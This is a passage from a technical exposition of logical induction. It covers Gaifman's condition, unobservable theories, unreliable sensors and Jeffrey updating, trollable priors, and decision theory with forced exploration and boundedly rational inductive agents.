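Suppose Q prints only finitely many marks, say seven. Then the price of φ stays above 1/8 of a dollar from day 8 on, so its limit is positive. But "Q never prints an eighth mark" is then a true statement whose instances a program can check, so by assumption its probability tends to 1. Since this statement contradicts φ, the price of φ must tend to 0, which contradicts the positive limit. Q therefore prints infinitely many marks, so φ is true. Each mark required a lower price than the one before, so the price of φ tends to 0 although φ is true.

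A logical inductor makes the opposite mistake. If its limiting price for φ were 0, φ would be true, so the axioms could not refute it, and non-dogmatism would make the price positive, a contradiction. The limiting price is therefore positive, so Q stops printing and φ is false. The reasoner keeps some belief in a false sentence that it can never refute, and never becomes certain of the true law that Q prints no more marks. Garrabrant and colleagues list Gaifman's condition among the desirable properties of a reasoner, but state that their algorithm cannot have it because the algorithm is computable, approximately coherent and non-dogmatic.

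Mercier and colleagues also consider what is possible without Gaifman's condition, requiring only that theorems have probability 1 and that probabilities add for sentences that provably exclude each other. Some limit-computable probabilities satisfy this. One can be built by going through the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping each one unless the sentences already kept refute it, and otherwise keeping its negation. The kept sentences get probability 1. Averaging several such theories with different assumptions about the data gives a probability that changes when the reasoner learns something.

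They prove that such a probability cannot be any easier to compute. If a program could compute one, another program could use it to build a completion of Peano arithmetic by choosing, sentence by sentence, a continuation with positive probability. But no program can build a completion. They also rule out probabilities that a program can approximate from only one side. They regard limit computability as too weak to be useful, because a reasoner never knows how close its current estimate is.

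The limiting forecasts of a logical inductor satisfy the requirements of Mercier and colleagues and are limit computable, so by this measure they are as easy to compute as possible. Unlike an average of finitely many complete theories, they are also non-dogmatic. The daily prices are computable, and the negative result does not apply to them because they don't give every theorem a price of $1. Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a computable probability that learns logic without knowing every theorem in advance, and the daily prices roughly do that.

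### Theories about things nobody observes

The law about flashes at least applies to events that a sensor reports, but many scientific theories concern things that no sensor reports. Suppose the lamp has a sealed case, and let T be the theory that a crystal inside produces the light. Neither T nor its negation ever enters the deductive process, so a bet on T never settles.

If T is true and its price stays at 40 cents, a trader might buy a share every day. Worlds where T is false always remain plausible, and in each of them the trader loses another 40 cents a day. Its losses are therefore unbounded, so it does not exploit the market. The same strategy would force up the price of an underpriced sentence that the deductive process eventually establishes.

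The price of T must still converge, and the Occam bounds keep it above a floor that depends on the length of the theory. Most importantly, T is logically linked to sentences that observation can settle. If T implies that a click accompanies each flash, its limiting price cannot exceed that of "a click accompanies flash 1". If the microphone records no click at flash 1, the price of T falls to 0.

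Without such a link, the observations can't favor one theory over another. Suppose a rival theory U holds that a gas produces the light, and both T and U imply that every flash is green. If T starts at 30 cents and U at 10 cents, conditioning on green flashes multiplies both prices by the same factor, so T remains three times as probable as U.

When evidence only makes a theory more likely, how strongly it supports the theory depends on opinions that observation never settles. Suppose a theory T makes a click likely but does not imply one. How far a click should raise the price of T depends on the prior price of "T and there is a click". That sentence is false if there is no click, but if there is one, its truth depends on T, which never settles. Two logical inductors can therefore disagree about how strongly the same click supports T, and later observations need not correct either of them.

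### Defect or fair verdict

The gap between the law and its instances matters little for forecasting. The sentence "every flash before number 2^n is green" is short, and the observations eventually prove it, so its price on day n tends to $1 as n grows. If day 100 is late enough, the reasoner is by then almost certain that the next 10^30 flashes will be green. The reasoner's doubts about the law itself don't affect an engineer who needs the lamp to stay green for a billion years.

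A logical inductor cannot remove the gap by satisfying Gaifman's condition only for the flashes, because this would force opinions about arithmetic too. The sentence "flash n is green exactly when n does not encode a proof of 1=0, and some number does encode one" implies that each ordinary flash is green while the law is false. A reasoner that satisfied the condition for flashes would have to give this sentence probability 0, which a logical inductor cannot do because the sentence is consistent with the axioms.

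The more serious objection is that the law's final price is arbitrary. Adding a well-funded trader to the market can push that price to any value strictly between $0 and $1. Two logical inductors given the same endless run of green flashes can therefore settle on 1 cent and 99 cents for the law, even though they make nearly the same forecasts for every flash.

It seems fair that the reasoner doesn't become certain, because no observation could distinguish an unbroken run of green flashes from one that breaks only at a non-standard number. The disagreement between 1 cent and 99 cents is harder to defend. It is harmless as long as every decision depends on flashes that somebody could see. But if a decision depends on the price of the law or of a theory like T, its outcome depends on which logical inductor the designer built.

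## Observations that may be wrong

A logical inductor never retracts an axiom, but sensors are sometimes wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that flash 3 was red and the report enters the deductive process, the price of "flash 3 is green" goes to zero and no later evidence can raise it.

Two contradictory axioms do far more damage. Suppose a faulty channel delivers bit 5 twice, once as a 1 and once as a 0, so that both b_5 and its negation enter the deductive process on day 6. A plausible world must make every established sentence true, and no world can make both of these true, so there are no plausible worlds from day 6 on.

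Whether a trader exploits the prices depends on the value of its holdings in each day's plausible worlds. From day 6 on there are no plausible worlds, so only the values from the first five days count. Those values have an upper limit because each day's order is finite. No trader's gains can therefore grow without limit, so every sequence of price lists satisfies the criterion, including one that prices "1+1=3" at $1 forever.

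In proving each property, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the established sentences are consistent. Their algorithm caps each trader's order by checking how much the trader could lose in each plausible world. If there are no plausible worlds, the cap is undefined, and a programmer would have to decide what happens next. If the programmer stops all trading, the algorithm has no orders to respond to and gives every sentence a price of zero.

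Two channels that report the same bits could soon contradict each other. If each gets one bit in a million wrong, they disagree on about two bits in every million, so at 1,000 bits per second the first contradiction arrives after about eight minutes on average.

### Recording only the reading

The standard fix is to weaken the axiom from "the door was open at time 5" to "channel 1 read 1 at time 5". If channel 2 read 0 at the same time, the axioms for both readings can be true, and the reasoner can be certain about the readings but unsure about the door.

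The repair still requires the reasoner to be certain of some evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the standard picture of learning leaves no room for doubt about the evidence and assumes that the reasoner updates on a piece of evidence exactly when it is true. This assumption is more plausible for "channel 1 read 1" than for "the door was open", but a memory fault could still create a record of a reading that never happened. Redundant hardware can make such faults rare, but the reasoner has no way to doubt its records.

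A drawback of this repair is that the axioms no longer mention the door, so the reasoner has to learn how readings relate to facts. This is a simple case of what the literature on naturalized induction calls a bridge hypothesis. If a guard checks the door every evening and the result enters the deductive process, bets on "the channel was right today" settle before the next forecast. The bias argument from real-time forecasting then applies, so the average price of that sentence approaches the channel's average reliability.

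If nobody checks, those bets never settle, and the criterion barely constrains the price. If the guard checks only every tenth day, traders can bet on those days alone and correct the price there, but on the other nine days the price can be almost anything.

Surprise checks don't fully solve the problem either. A trader can make a bet that counts only if the guard checks, by buying "the channel was right and the guard checked" and selling a matching number of shares in "the guard checked". This bet settles whether or not the guard checks, so the price of "the channel was right" conditional on a check becomes accurate. But the criterion doesn't constrain the price conditional on no check, so the reasoner has to start with the belief that unchecked days resemble checked ones. A designer can install this belief for any finite list of days by adding a well-funded trader, like the one that steers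 the limits of universal inductors.

### A camera that gets worse

Suppose a camera above a door sends one bit a day, which is 1 if the camera detects a visitor. The camera is right on 95% of days up to day 1,000 and on 60% of days after that, and nobody announces the change. Each evening, a guard determines whether the camera was right.

Assume the market has learned the 95% figure by day 1,000. A trader starts with $1 and each day sells 0.1 shares of "the camera was right today" for every dollar it has. At a price of 95 cents, its wealth is multiplied by 0.995 when the camera is right and by 1.095 when it is wrong. The trader typically loses about a fifth of its money in the first 1,000 days. If the price stays at 95 cents after the change, the trader recovers that loss within a week and then doubles its money about every three weeks.

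If no efficient method can predict the camera's errors, the criterion requires the price to tend to 60 cents, as it would for a coin with that bias. The criterion doesn't limit how long this takes, but the 2016 algorithm does, by limiting how much each trader can gain. The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, by 2^−(k+b). It keeps the combined gains from all the scaled orders below $1, and the other traders' scaled losses total at most $2, so trader k's original orders can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

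If k + b is 40, the limit is about $3.3 trillion. This trader would reach it after roughly 870 days at a price of 95 cents, so the price would have to move before then. But k is the trader's position in a list of all programs, and a program 100 bits long could be around position 2^100, so the limit is useless in practice.

A Bayesian who assumes that the camera has a fixed, unknown reliability also adapts slowly. Starting with all reliabilities equally likely, this reasoner estimates after day 1,000 that the camera has a 94.9% chance of being right. After another 1,000 days in which the camera is right 60% of the time, the estimate is still 77.5%, because the old days count as much as the new ones. A Bayesian whose hypotheses allow for sudden changes would adapt faster.

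Suppose there is no guard. If visitors come on half of all days, independently from day to day, the camera reads 1 on half of the days both before and after the change, so the change can't be detected from the readings alone.

If visitors come on 10% of days and the camera becomes less reliable, the share of 1s jumps from 14% to 42%. Market prices will come to reflect the new share because bets on the readings settle. But the jump could also mean that the camera is as reliable as ever and visitors now come on 41% of days. One logical inductor can attribute the jump to the camera while another attributes it to more visitors, and no reading will show which is right.

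Adding cameras can help identify a faulty one. A second camera that is 95% reliable, with independent errors, agrees with the first on 90.5% of days before the change and 59% after it. The drop shows that something is wrong, but not which camera is at fault. If a third camera of the same quality still agrees with the second on 90.5% of days, the first camera is probably at fault. This conclusion assumes that the errors are independent. A shared fault that usually made the second and third cameras wrong on the same days could produce exactly the same three rates of agreement.

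### Evidence short of certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the assumption that evidence must arrive as a certainty. Conditioning on a sentence A raises its probability to 1 and leaves all probabilities conditional on A unchanged. Jeffrey's rule keeps the second part but lets the probability of A move to any value c:

P_new(B) = c · P(B | A) + (1 − c) · P(B | not A)

Suppose a guard looks at the door through fog. Before looking, the guard gives "there is a visitor" a probability of 50%. The chance of a parcel is 30% if there is a visitor and 2% if there isn't, so the overall chance is 16%. The glance raises the probability of a visitor to 80%. By Jeffrey's rule, the chance of a parcel becomes 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 2% = 24.4%. If the guard had been certain of the visitor, the chance of a parcel would have been 30%.

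The result of two such updates can depend on their order. Suppose A and B are both true with probability 40%, both false with probability 40%, and each true alone with probability 10%. Moving B to 60% raises A to 56%. Moving A to 60% then raises B to about 62%. In the opposite order, A ends at about 62% and B at 60%.

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence avoids this by specifying how strongly the evidence favors A over its negation, rather than A's final probability. In the example, each update becomes evidence that favors truth by 3 to 2. We multiply the probability of each of the four cases by 3 if A is true in that case and by 2 if it is false, do the same for B, and rescale. Both sentences end at about 66% in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Demski considers virtual evidence equivalent to Jeffrey's updates but more practical.

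If a camera is 95% reliable, a reading of 1 favors a visitor by 19 to 1. When visitors come on 10% of days, that reading raises the probability of a visitor to 68%. If the camera's reliability drops to 60%, the same reading favors a visitor by only 3 to 2 and raises the probability to only 14%. A reasoner that misses the drop is therefore badly wrong about visitors, whichever rule it uses.

The reasoner gets the same two figures by ordinary conditioning on "the camera read 1", if it has probabilities for that reading with and without a visitor. Virtual evidence is therefore mostly a convenience for a sensor with recorded readings. It is more useful when there is no recorded sentence to condition on, as with the guard's impression in the fog.

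Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to an assumption that Jeffrey's rule shares with conditioning, that a change in a sentence's probability leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged. When we learn that a sentence is true, we may also change our minds about what makes it true, which can change those conditional probabilities. For example, a guard might hear an alarm and suspect from its faltering sound that the wiring is at fault. The guard is certain that the alarm rang, but now thinks a burglar is less likely given an alarm. Yablo proposes a generalization of Bayes's rule that allows both the sentence's probability and the probabilities conditional on it to change.

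### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey called his broader position radical probabilism. It allows a reasoner's probabilities to change without any sentence becoming certain, and without following a rule fixed in advance. Its main constraint is that a bookmaker who knows the reasoner's current probabilities, but not how they will change, must not be able to guarantee a profit.

In a June 2020 talk, Demski presented this view as a lesson of logical induction. Yuan had described a kind of belief change that requires it. Our beliefs about the digits of π change when we think for longer, and conditioning a distribution over models can't represent this. Conditioning does work when a mathematician who accepts Peano arithmetic comes to believe that it is consistent, because that belief excludes some models.

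A logical inductor's prices can change from one day to the next even if the deductive process adds no sentences. The 2016 algorithm, for example, adds another trader each day. There may be no true sentence that explains the change.

The prices still have properties that conditioning does not guarantee, such as convergence. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time and gives each possibility probability 1/2, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both hypotheses return to 50%, and the next flip raises one of them to 60%. A fair coin returns to equal numbers infinitely often, so these probabilities never converge, whereas a logical inductor's price for "this is the 60% coin" does.

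The reasoner should also raise today's price for a sentence if it expects tomorrow's price to be higher. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to do this approximately.

However, logical induction is only partly radical in Jeffrey's sense. Its prices can change without any new sentence becoming certain, but its deductive process outputs only sentences that are treated as certain. It can't output a report that a door is 80% likely to be open, so a designer has to enter a record that the report was made and let trading determine how much that record affects the price of "the door is open".

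### A theorem prover as a sensor

A program that searches for proofs and prints the theorems it finds is also a source of reports. If the reasoner enters each printed sentence as an axiom, it trusts the program completely, and a bug that prints "1=0" would leave no plausible worlds. It is safer to record only that the program printed the sentence.

If the record comes from a prover, the reasoner can learn the link from record to fact without a guard. Suppose the prover prints only theorems and the reasoner has its source code. For any quickly generated list of sentences s_1, s_2, and so on, the claim "if the prover prints s_n within 2^n steps, then s_n" is a theorem for every n, because either the prover prints s_n in that time, and s_n is a theorem, or a long enough calculation shows that it doesn't. Logical inductors learn such sequences of theorems, so the price of the nth claim on day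 n approaches $1 as n grows. A calculation can't connect a camera's readings to a door in this way.

Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general rule that everything the prover prints is true, at least if the prover eventually prints every theorem. That rule would imply that the axioms are consistent, and if they are consistent, they cannot be used to prove it.

Learning that the prover printed a sentence can also support different conclusions from learning that the sentence is true. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of true and false for two open conjectures, A and B. Learning "A implies B" excludes the case where A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

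Now suppose the reasoner also thinks the prover is certain to print "A implies B" first if both conjectures are true, but would do so only a third of the time if A is false. The three remaining cases now have weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probability of A rises to 60%. The same line can lower or raise the reasoner's belief in A, depending on how likely it thinks the prover was to print that line first in each case.

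### Pushing belief up and down

This difference matters when someone else decides which proofs the reasoner sees. Consider a Bayesian with a fixed, computable prior that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. Let A be a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A "troll" who shows the reasoner only theorems can push its belief in A as low as the troll likes.

The troll looks for a sentence B such that "A implies B" is a theorem, but the reasoner gives B a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Such a B must exist, because otherwise the reasoner would give every consequence of A a probability above 1/2 given A, and every sentence that A refutes a probability below 1/2. A program could then use these probabilities to answer "yes" to everything that Peano arithmetic with A as an extra axiom proves, and "no" to everything it refutes. No program can do this, by the argument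 in the comparison with M about the machine that asks about its own output.

When the reasoner learns "A implies B", it rules out the cases where A is true and B is false. These make up at least half of the probability of A, while the cases where A is false all remain. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half. If A starts at 50%, its probability is at most 33% after one such theorem, 20% after two, 11% after three, and below 0.1% after ten.

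The troll can then do the same with "not A" and push the belief in A back above 99.9%. Since the axioms neither prove nor disprove A, the troll can repeat this forever. The troll can also show every other theorem, so the reasoner eventually sees the same theorems an honest prover would show it, in a different order.

Demski's theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that, for a class of computable priors, conditioning on the fact that a theorem has been proved, as well as on what it states, isn't enough to fix this. Someone who chooses the order of the proofs can still prevent convergence, and can drive the probability of a wide variety of sentences up or down at any time. The theorem assumes a particular form of coherence for beliefs about provability. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called this assumption highly questionable as a model of bounded rationality, partly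 because of this result.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists the troll. Much like Demski's 2012 prior, it builds a random theory by drawing sentences from a fixed distribution μ that gives each one a positive probability, but it checks for contradictions using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat also interprets the sequence differently, taking the nth sentence drawn to represent the nth thing that somebody proves or observes.

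When a proof of "A implies B" arrives as the 40th announcement, the reasoner conditions on "the 40th sentence is 'A implies B'", which is more specific than learning that the sentence is true. Every sequence that contains "not A" also contains "A implies B", so learning only that "A implies B" appears somewhere favors "not A". Learning that it came 40th, before anything had settled A, doesn't favor "not A" in this way.

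As long as the announcements haven't settled A, the next draw could be A itself, so the reasoner's probability for A is at least μ(A). Similarly, it is at most 1 − μ(not A). If μ gives A and not A a probability of 1% each, the reasoner's probability for A stays between 1% and 99% whatever the troll does.

The belief also converges, even if the announcements never settle A. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and has nearly all of the probability under μ. The sentences outside the set are so improbable that A or its negation will almost certainly come up first, so the probability of A depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values the announcements still allow for the set. There are finitely many combinations, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out more of them, and after that the probability of A hardly changes. The limit depends on which sentences are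 eventually announced, not on their order.

The floor protects only a few sentences well. The probabilities under μ sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a floor of 1% or more. According to a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense, for all but finitely many sentences. Like Demski's prior, this one generalizes badly, so a long run of green flashes barely raises the probability that the next one is green.

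A logical inductor also resists the troll, although it isn't exactly Bayesian. The trolling argument assumes a fixed prior that the troll can consult, but a logical inductor revises its prices every day for reasons other than new theorems. Its prices converge for every computable deductive process, including one in which a program reads each day's prices and picks the next theorem to do as much damage as possible. The convergence theorem doesn't limit how many times the program can push a price up and down before the price settles.

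## From forecasting to acting

An agent's observations depend on what it does. If it turns its camera left, it records what is on the left, and it may have turned the camera because of its own forecasts. The market's prices then help cause the reports they are used to predict.

An agent's actions can affect later reports without harming its forecasts. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues sets each day's prices from that day's orders and the reports received so far, so it doesn't need to know which reports will come next. The formal definition requires a program that computes the list of reports, but the algorithm uses this program only to get each day's list, which a sensor can deliver instead. The next report can come from a coin, a lever the agent pulls, or an opponent who reacts to the day's prices. The agent only has to post its price for each report before it arrives.

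The argument against lasting bias still works, because a bit changes a trader's wealth by the same amount whatever caused it. But an environment that reacts to the prices can make individual bits hard to forecast, as Putnam's diagonal stream does.

These guarantees cover only what the agent actually observes. To choose well, the agent also needs to know what it would observe after each action it could take, but it takes only one.

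### An agent that compares conditional prices

The simplest way to turn a market into an agent is to have it compute the expected reward conditional on taking each available action, then take the action with the highest expected reward. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward for an action is the conditional price of "the reward is 1" given "the agent takes this action".

Suppose the agent pulls one of two arms each day. The left arm gives 1 point on 60% of days and the right arm on 80%. The market correctly prices the left arm at 60 cents, but its conditional price for the right arm is 30 cents. The agent therefore pulls the left arm every day, and bets on that arm keep its price near 60 cents.

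If the agent pulls left, no bet corrects the price for the right arm. Suppose each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, "the agent pulls right today" costs 1 cent, and "the agent pulls right and it pays" costs 0.3 cents. Together these prices imply that the right arm pays 30% of the time. A trader who knows the true rate is 80% buys 100 shares of the second sentence and sells 30 shares of the first, each for a total of 30 cents. If the agent pulled right, the trader would gain $70 when the arm paid and lose $30 when it didn't, for an average gain of $50. But the agent pulls left, so all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. A trader who keeps the implied price at 30 cents loses nothing either.

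If the right arm were overpriced at 95 cents, the agent would pull it, the bets would settle, and the price would fall to 80 cents, so only excessive pessimism can last. Such pessimism can arise without a strange market, since a Bayesian who chooses in the same way can also get stuck. If this reasoner starts with all payout rates equally likely and the right arm fails on its first two pulls, which happens 4% of the time, its estimate for that arm falls to 25%. It then stays with the left arm unless its estimate for the left arm also drops below 25%.

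*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a logical inductor can make this mistake even when the payoffs are part of the problem's definition. The agent takes either $5 or $10, and its reward is the amount divided by 10. One can build a logical inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money and uses conditional bets to hold the expected reward at about 0.5 for taking $5 and about 0 for taking $10. The agent therefore takes $5, so the bets on $5 are accurate and the bets on $10 never settle. The trader keeps its money and does the same every day, so the agent always takes $5.

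For each day, it is a theorem that taking $10 gives a reward of 1, so the market's price for "the agent takes $10 and the reward is not 1" tends to zero. But the price of "the agent takes $10" also tends to zero, and the criterion doesn't control the ratio of the two. A market that obeyed the laws of probability every day, and gave probability 1 to everything already proved, would get this case right. That doesn't help with the levers, because no proof connects pulling the right arm to a payout.

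Another difficulty arises if the agent is a fixed program, because its choice is then a mathematical fact. If it does not take the $10, the sentence "the agent takes $10" is refutable, and a price conditional on that sentence is conditional on a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues list such questions among their open problems. They give the example of a mathematician in 1993 asking what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. A sensible answer then was that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, assuming it false gives a contradiction, from which everything follows. A logical inductor's conditional prices may well be reasonable before the sentence is refuted, but no theorem guarantees this.

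### Forced exploration

The standard remedy is to make the agent sometimes take an action it thinks is worse. Suppose that on day n it pulls the arm with the lower conditional price with probability 1/n, and otherwise pulls the other arm. The expected number of such trials in the first 1,000 days is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5,

and in the first million days it is about 14.4. The share of days given up to exploration therefore shrinks to zero.

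The sum of the exploration probabilities must grow without limit, as it does for 1/n. If the draws are also independent, the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1. Infinitely many bets on the neglected arm then settle, and a trader with better estimates can keep profiting from a wrong price, provided that the market also prices exploration at close to its true chance of 1/n. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the expected number of trials would be only about 1.6, and exploration would eventually stop with probability 1. The market's estimate for the neglected arm could then stay wrong forever.

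Trials accumulate slowly when the agent explores this rarely. At a rate of 1/n on day n, it needs about 10^43 days to make 100 trials. A rate of 1/√n gives about 62 trials in the first 1,000 days, and the share of days spent exploring still shrinks to zero.

Exploration can't repair an irreversible outcome. Suppose pulling the right arm destroys the machine. An agent whose exploration probabilities have an infinite sum will eventually pull it with probability 1. If the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, starting on day 2 because exploration would be certain on day 1, it gets through the first 1,000 days with probability 1/2 · 2/3 · … · 999/1000 = 1/1000.

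Exploration can also give the wrong answer when the outcome depends on what the agent normally does. In Garrabrant's example, with simpler numbers, an agent takes either 5 or 10 points and also receives one point for each cent of the market's price for "the agent takes 5 today". It explores on 1% of days. If it usually takes 5, the price is 99 cents, so it gets 104 points on a normal day and 109 on a day when exploration makes it take 10. Taking 10 looks better by 5 points, so the agent switches. The price then falls to 1 cent, and the agent gets 11 points on a normal day. It gets only 6 when it explores, so it keeps taking 10, even though it got 93 more points on a normal day before it switched.

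Each trial measured the effect of a departure that the market didn't predict. A settled habit of taking 5 has a different effect because the market predicts it. The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that explores against an opponent who tries to imitate it learns to defect, because its random defections are independent of the opponent's prediction and so look profitable.

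A predictor that foresees every exploration removes this problem but not a second one, which Garrabrant describes. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin that the predictor doesn't see. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives 100 extra points if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 on tails. Taking 5 on tails and 10 on heads earns 57.5 points on average, while always taking 10 earns 10. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent can no longer get the bonus and 10 is better than 5, so it learns always to take 10. A Bayesian could avoid this by using its original prior to choose a whole policy before looking at the coin. Nobody knew how to do the same with a logical inductor, which has no fixed prior to go back to. Garrabrant tried universal inductors, but they didn't work for this purpose.

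### Hypotheses that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach and defines no reward for options the agent didn't pick. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. On day t it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get as e_t, then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1.

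A hypothesis has the same form as the agent. Each day it recommends an option and promises a reward h_t, for example "pull the right arm and get 0.79". The hypotheses considered might be all those that a program can compute within a given time limit.

A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't overestimate. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T days may stay above zero by any fixed margin for only finitely many T.
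2. It covers every hypothesis. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on only finitely many days, or the agent has tested it and the tests went badly enough.

A test of a hypothesis is a day on which the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends. Its record is the sum of r_t − h_t over its tests. The second condition requires that if a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, its record tends to minus infinity along the days when the agent rejects it.

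Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, but then every hypothesis with a positive promise would outpromise it. It could avoid being outpromised by always estimating 1, but then it would overestimate.

The two conditions together prevent the agent from staying stuck on the left arm. Its estimate there is at most about 0.6, so the hypothesis "pull right and get 0.79" promises more every day, and the agent must test it infinitely often. Each test earns 0.8 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test instead of falling. The second condition therefore requires the agent to raise its estimate to at least 0.79 on all but finitely many days. Under the first condition, it must then earn at least that much on average, so it can pull the left arm on at most 5% of days in the long run. Repeating the argument with promises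 of 0.799, 0.7999 and so on shows that this share must go to zero.

Promises also protect against unfair tests. Suppose the agent chooses a number from a new list each day and receives it as its reward. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the largest otherwise. If the agent tests the first policy on days when every number is below 1/2 and the second on the other days, the worse policy has the higher average reward. With promises, the first policy can promise the exact amount it will get each day. Its record then never falls below 0, whichever days the agent tests it on, so the agent can't go on rejecting it.

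### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and each day bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does, and receives the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward.

On day n, hypothesis number i also receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Together, the hypotheses receive at most 1.65/n on day n, so the average total paid per day goes to zero.

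No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so wealth never becomes negative. The agent's total overestimation is the bids the hypotheses have paid minus the rewards they have received, and this can't exceed their total allowances. After 1,000 days these come to at most 12.3, so the average overestimation is at most about 0.012. For the second condition, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid. Its wealth must then be below its promise, and so below 1, which means it has lost nearly all of its allowances in tests. Since its total allowance grows without limit, its record must sink without limit if this keeps happening.

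The allowance produces exploration, but as slowly as the 1/n schedule does. If hypothesis 3 has a wealth of 0.3 on day 500 and has to outbid a rival that bids 0.6, its allowance won't raise its wealth enough until about day 7,400.

If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the agent needs more time than that, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. If the agent ran within the same limit, some hypothesis could compute its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would reject the hypothesis forever without testing it. This argument requires that on infinitely many days the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

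### What the criterion guarantees for decisions

The basic guarantee is that if an efficient program can identify an option each day that pays at least L_t when the agent takes it, then the agent's average reward is in the long run at least the average of L_t. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of at least L_t, which is correct whenever the agent takes the option.

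The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents covers decision problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program picks A on this problem and 0 if it picks B. An agent that knew all mathematical truths and always chose the best option would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to pick A, and the share of days on which it picks B tends to zero.

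In many theories of learning, the goal is instead low regret, the gap between the reward of the best option and the reward the agent got. In the problem with options A and B, a deterministic agent that always picks A has a regret of 1/2 every day, because the reward for B would have been 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a case in which minimizing regret means minimizing reward. If the agent picks A with probability p, the reward is 1/4 + p/2 for A and p/4 more than that for B. An agent that always picks A gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always picks B gets 1/4 with no regret.

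The guarantee requires the option to give a reward of at least L_t on every day the agent takes it, including test days. A predictor that runs the agent's program can predict the tests, so the rewards on test days are as informative as those the agent would get by taking the option habitually. If the predictor can't predict the tests, as in Garrabrant's case with the bonus, the agent may not get the promised reward on those days, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

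When two such agents play the same game repeatedly, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone with a fixed move. They can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each considers only that day's reward. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why an unsolved sum is like an unseen coin

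Suppose that on day t the agent can take either a sure reward x_t or a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take the sure reward and get x_t" is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. If the digits are 1 half the time on the test days, the hypothesis "take the digit and get 0.49" gains about 0.01 per test, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. Replacing 0.49 with values closer and closer to 1/2 shows that the agent has to earn, on average, at least the larger of x_t and 1/2. If it can't guess the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x_t is above 1/2, on all but a vanishing share of days.

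The argument stays the same if we replace the digit with a coin flip the agent hasn't seen. The criterion refers only to options, promises and rewards, not to sentences or a deductive process, so it doesn't distinguish a fact the agent could work out from one it would have to observe. In both cases the agent chooses first and then receives a numerical reward.

Logical and empirical uncertainty also differ in how they respond to more computing time. With enough of it, the hypotheses could calculate the digit, as the market's traders could, but no amount of computation would help them predict the coin.

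For digits, the theorem assumes they are random in the sense that no rule running within the agent's own time limit can pick out a set of days on which the digits have a different average. Limiting only the hypotheses would not be enough, because the agent chooses the test days, and its choice could then be correlated with the digits. For independent coin flips, the result holds with probability 1.

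### What the theory gives up

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, whether or not a decision depends on it. A boundedly rational inductive agent makes one estimate a day, of its reward. Its estimates reflect whether the camera is faulty or a law is true only where that affects its decisions. Such an agent's criterion also doesn't imply the consistency among beliefs that the logical induction criterion does, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They conjecture that such an agent could be built from a logical inductor that explores at random, but they don't want to require randomness of a rational agent.

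The guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no bound on how long that takes. They also concern only the current day's reward, so the theory doesn't cover planning. Extending the auction to plans is difficult. Suppose an action today leads to a coin flip tomorrow, followed by a reward of 15 on heads or 5 on tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to that reward. If a rival may buy the right for slightly more than 10 after the flip, the rival will do so only on heads. The first bidder then gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, or 7.5 on average, so it stops bidding 10 even though the plan is worth that on average. If bidders can refuse to sell, a rich early bidder can keep the rights to distant rewards and shut out better bidders.

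The theory also doesn't protect the agent from ruin. The agent has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimates, including one that promises a reward of 1 for pulling the arm that destroys the machine. If every option gives a reward of 0 from then on, the agent's estimates fall to 0 and every hypothesis that promises more fails its tests. The agent still meets both conditions, because they compare it only with the rewards available on the days it actually faced.

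## Naturalized induction

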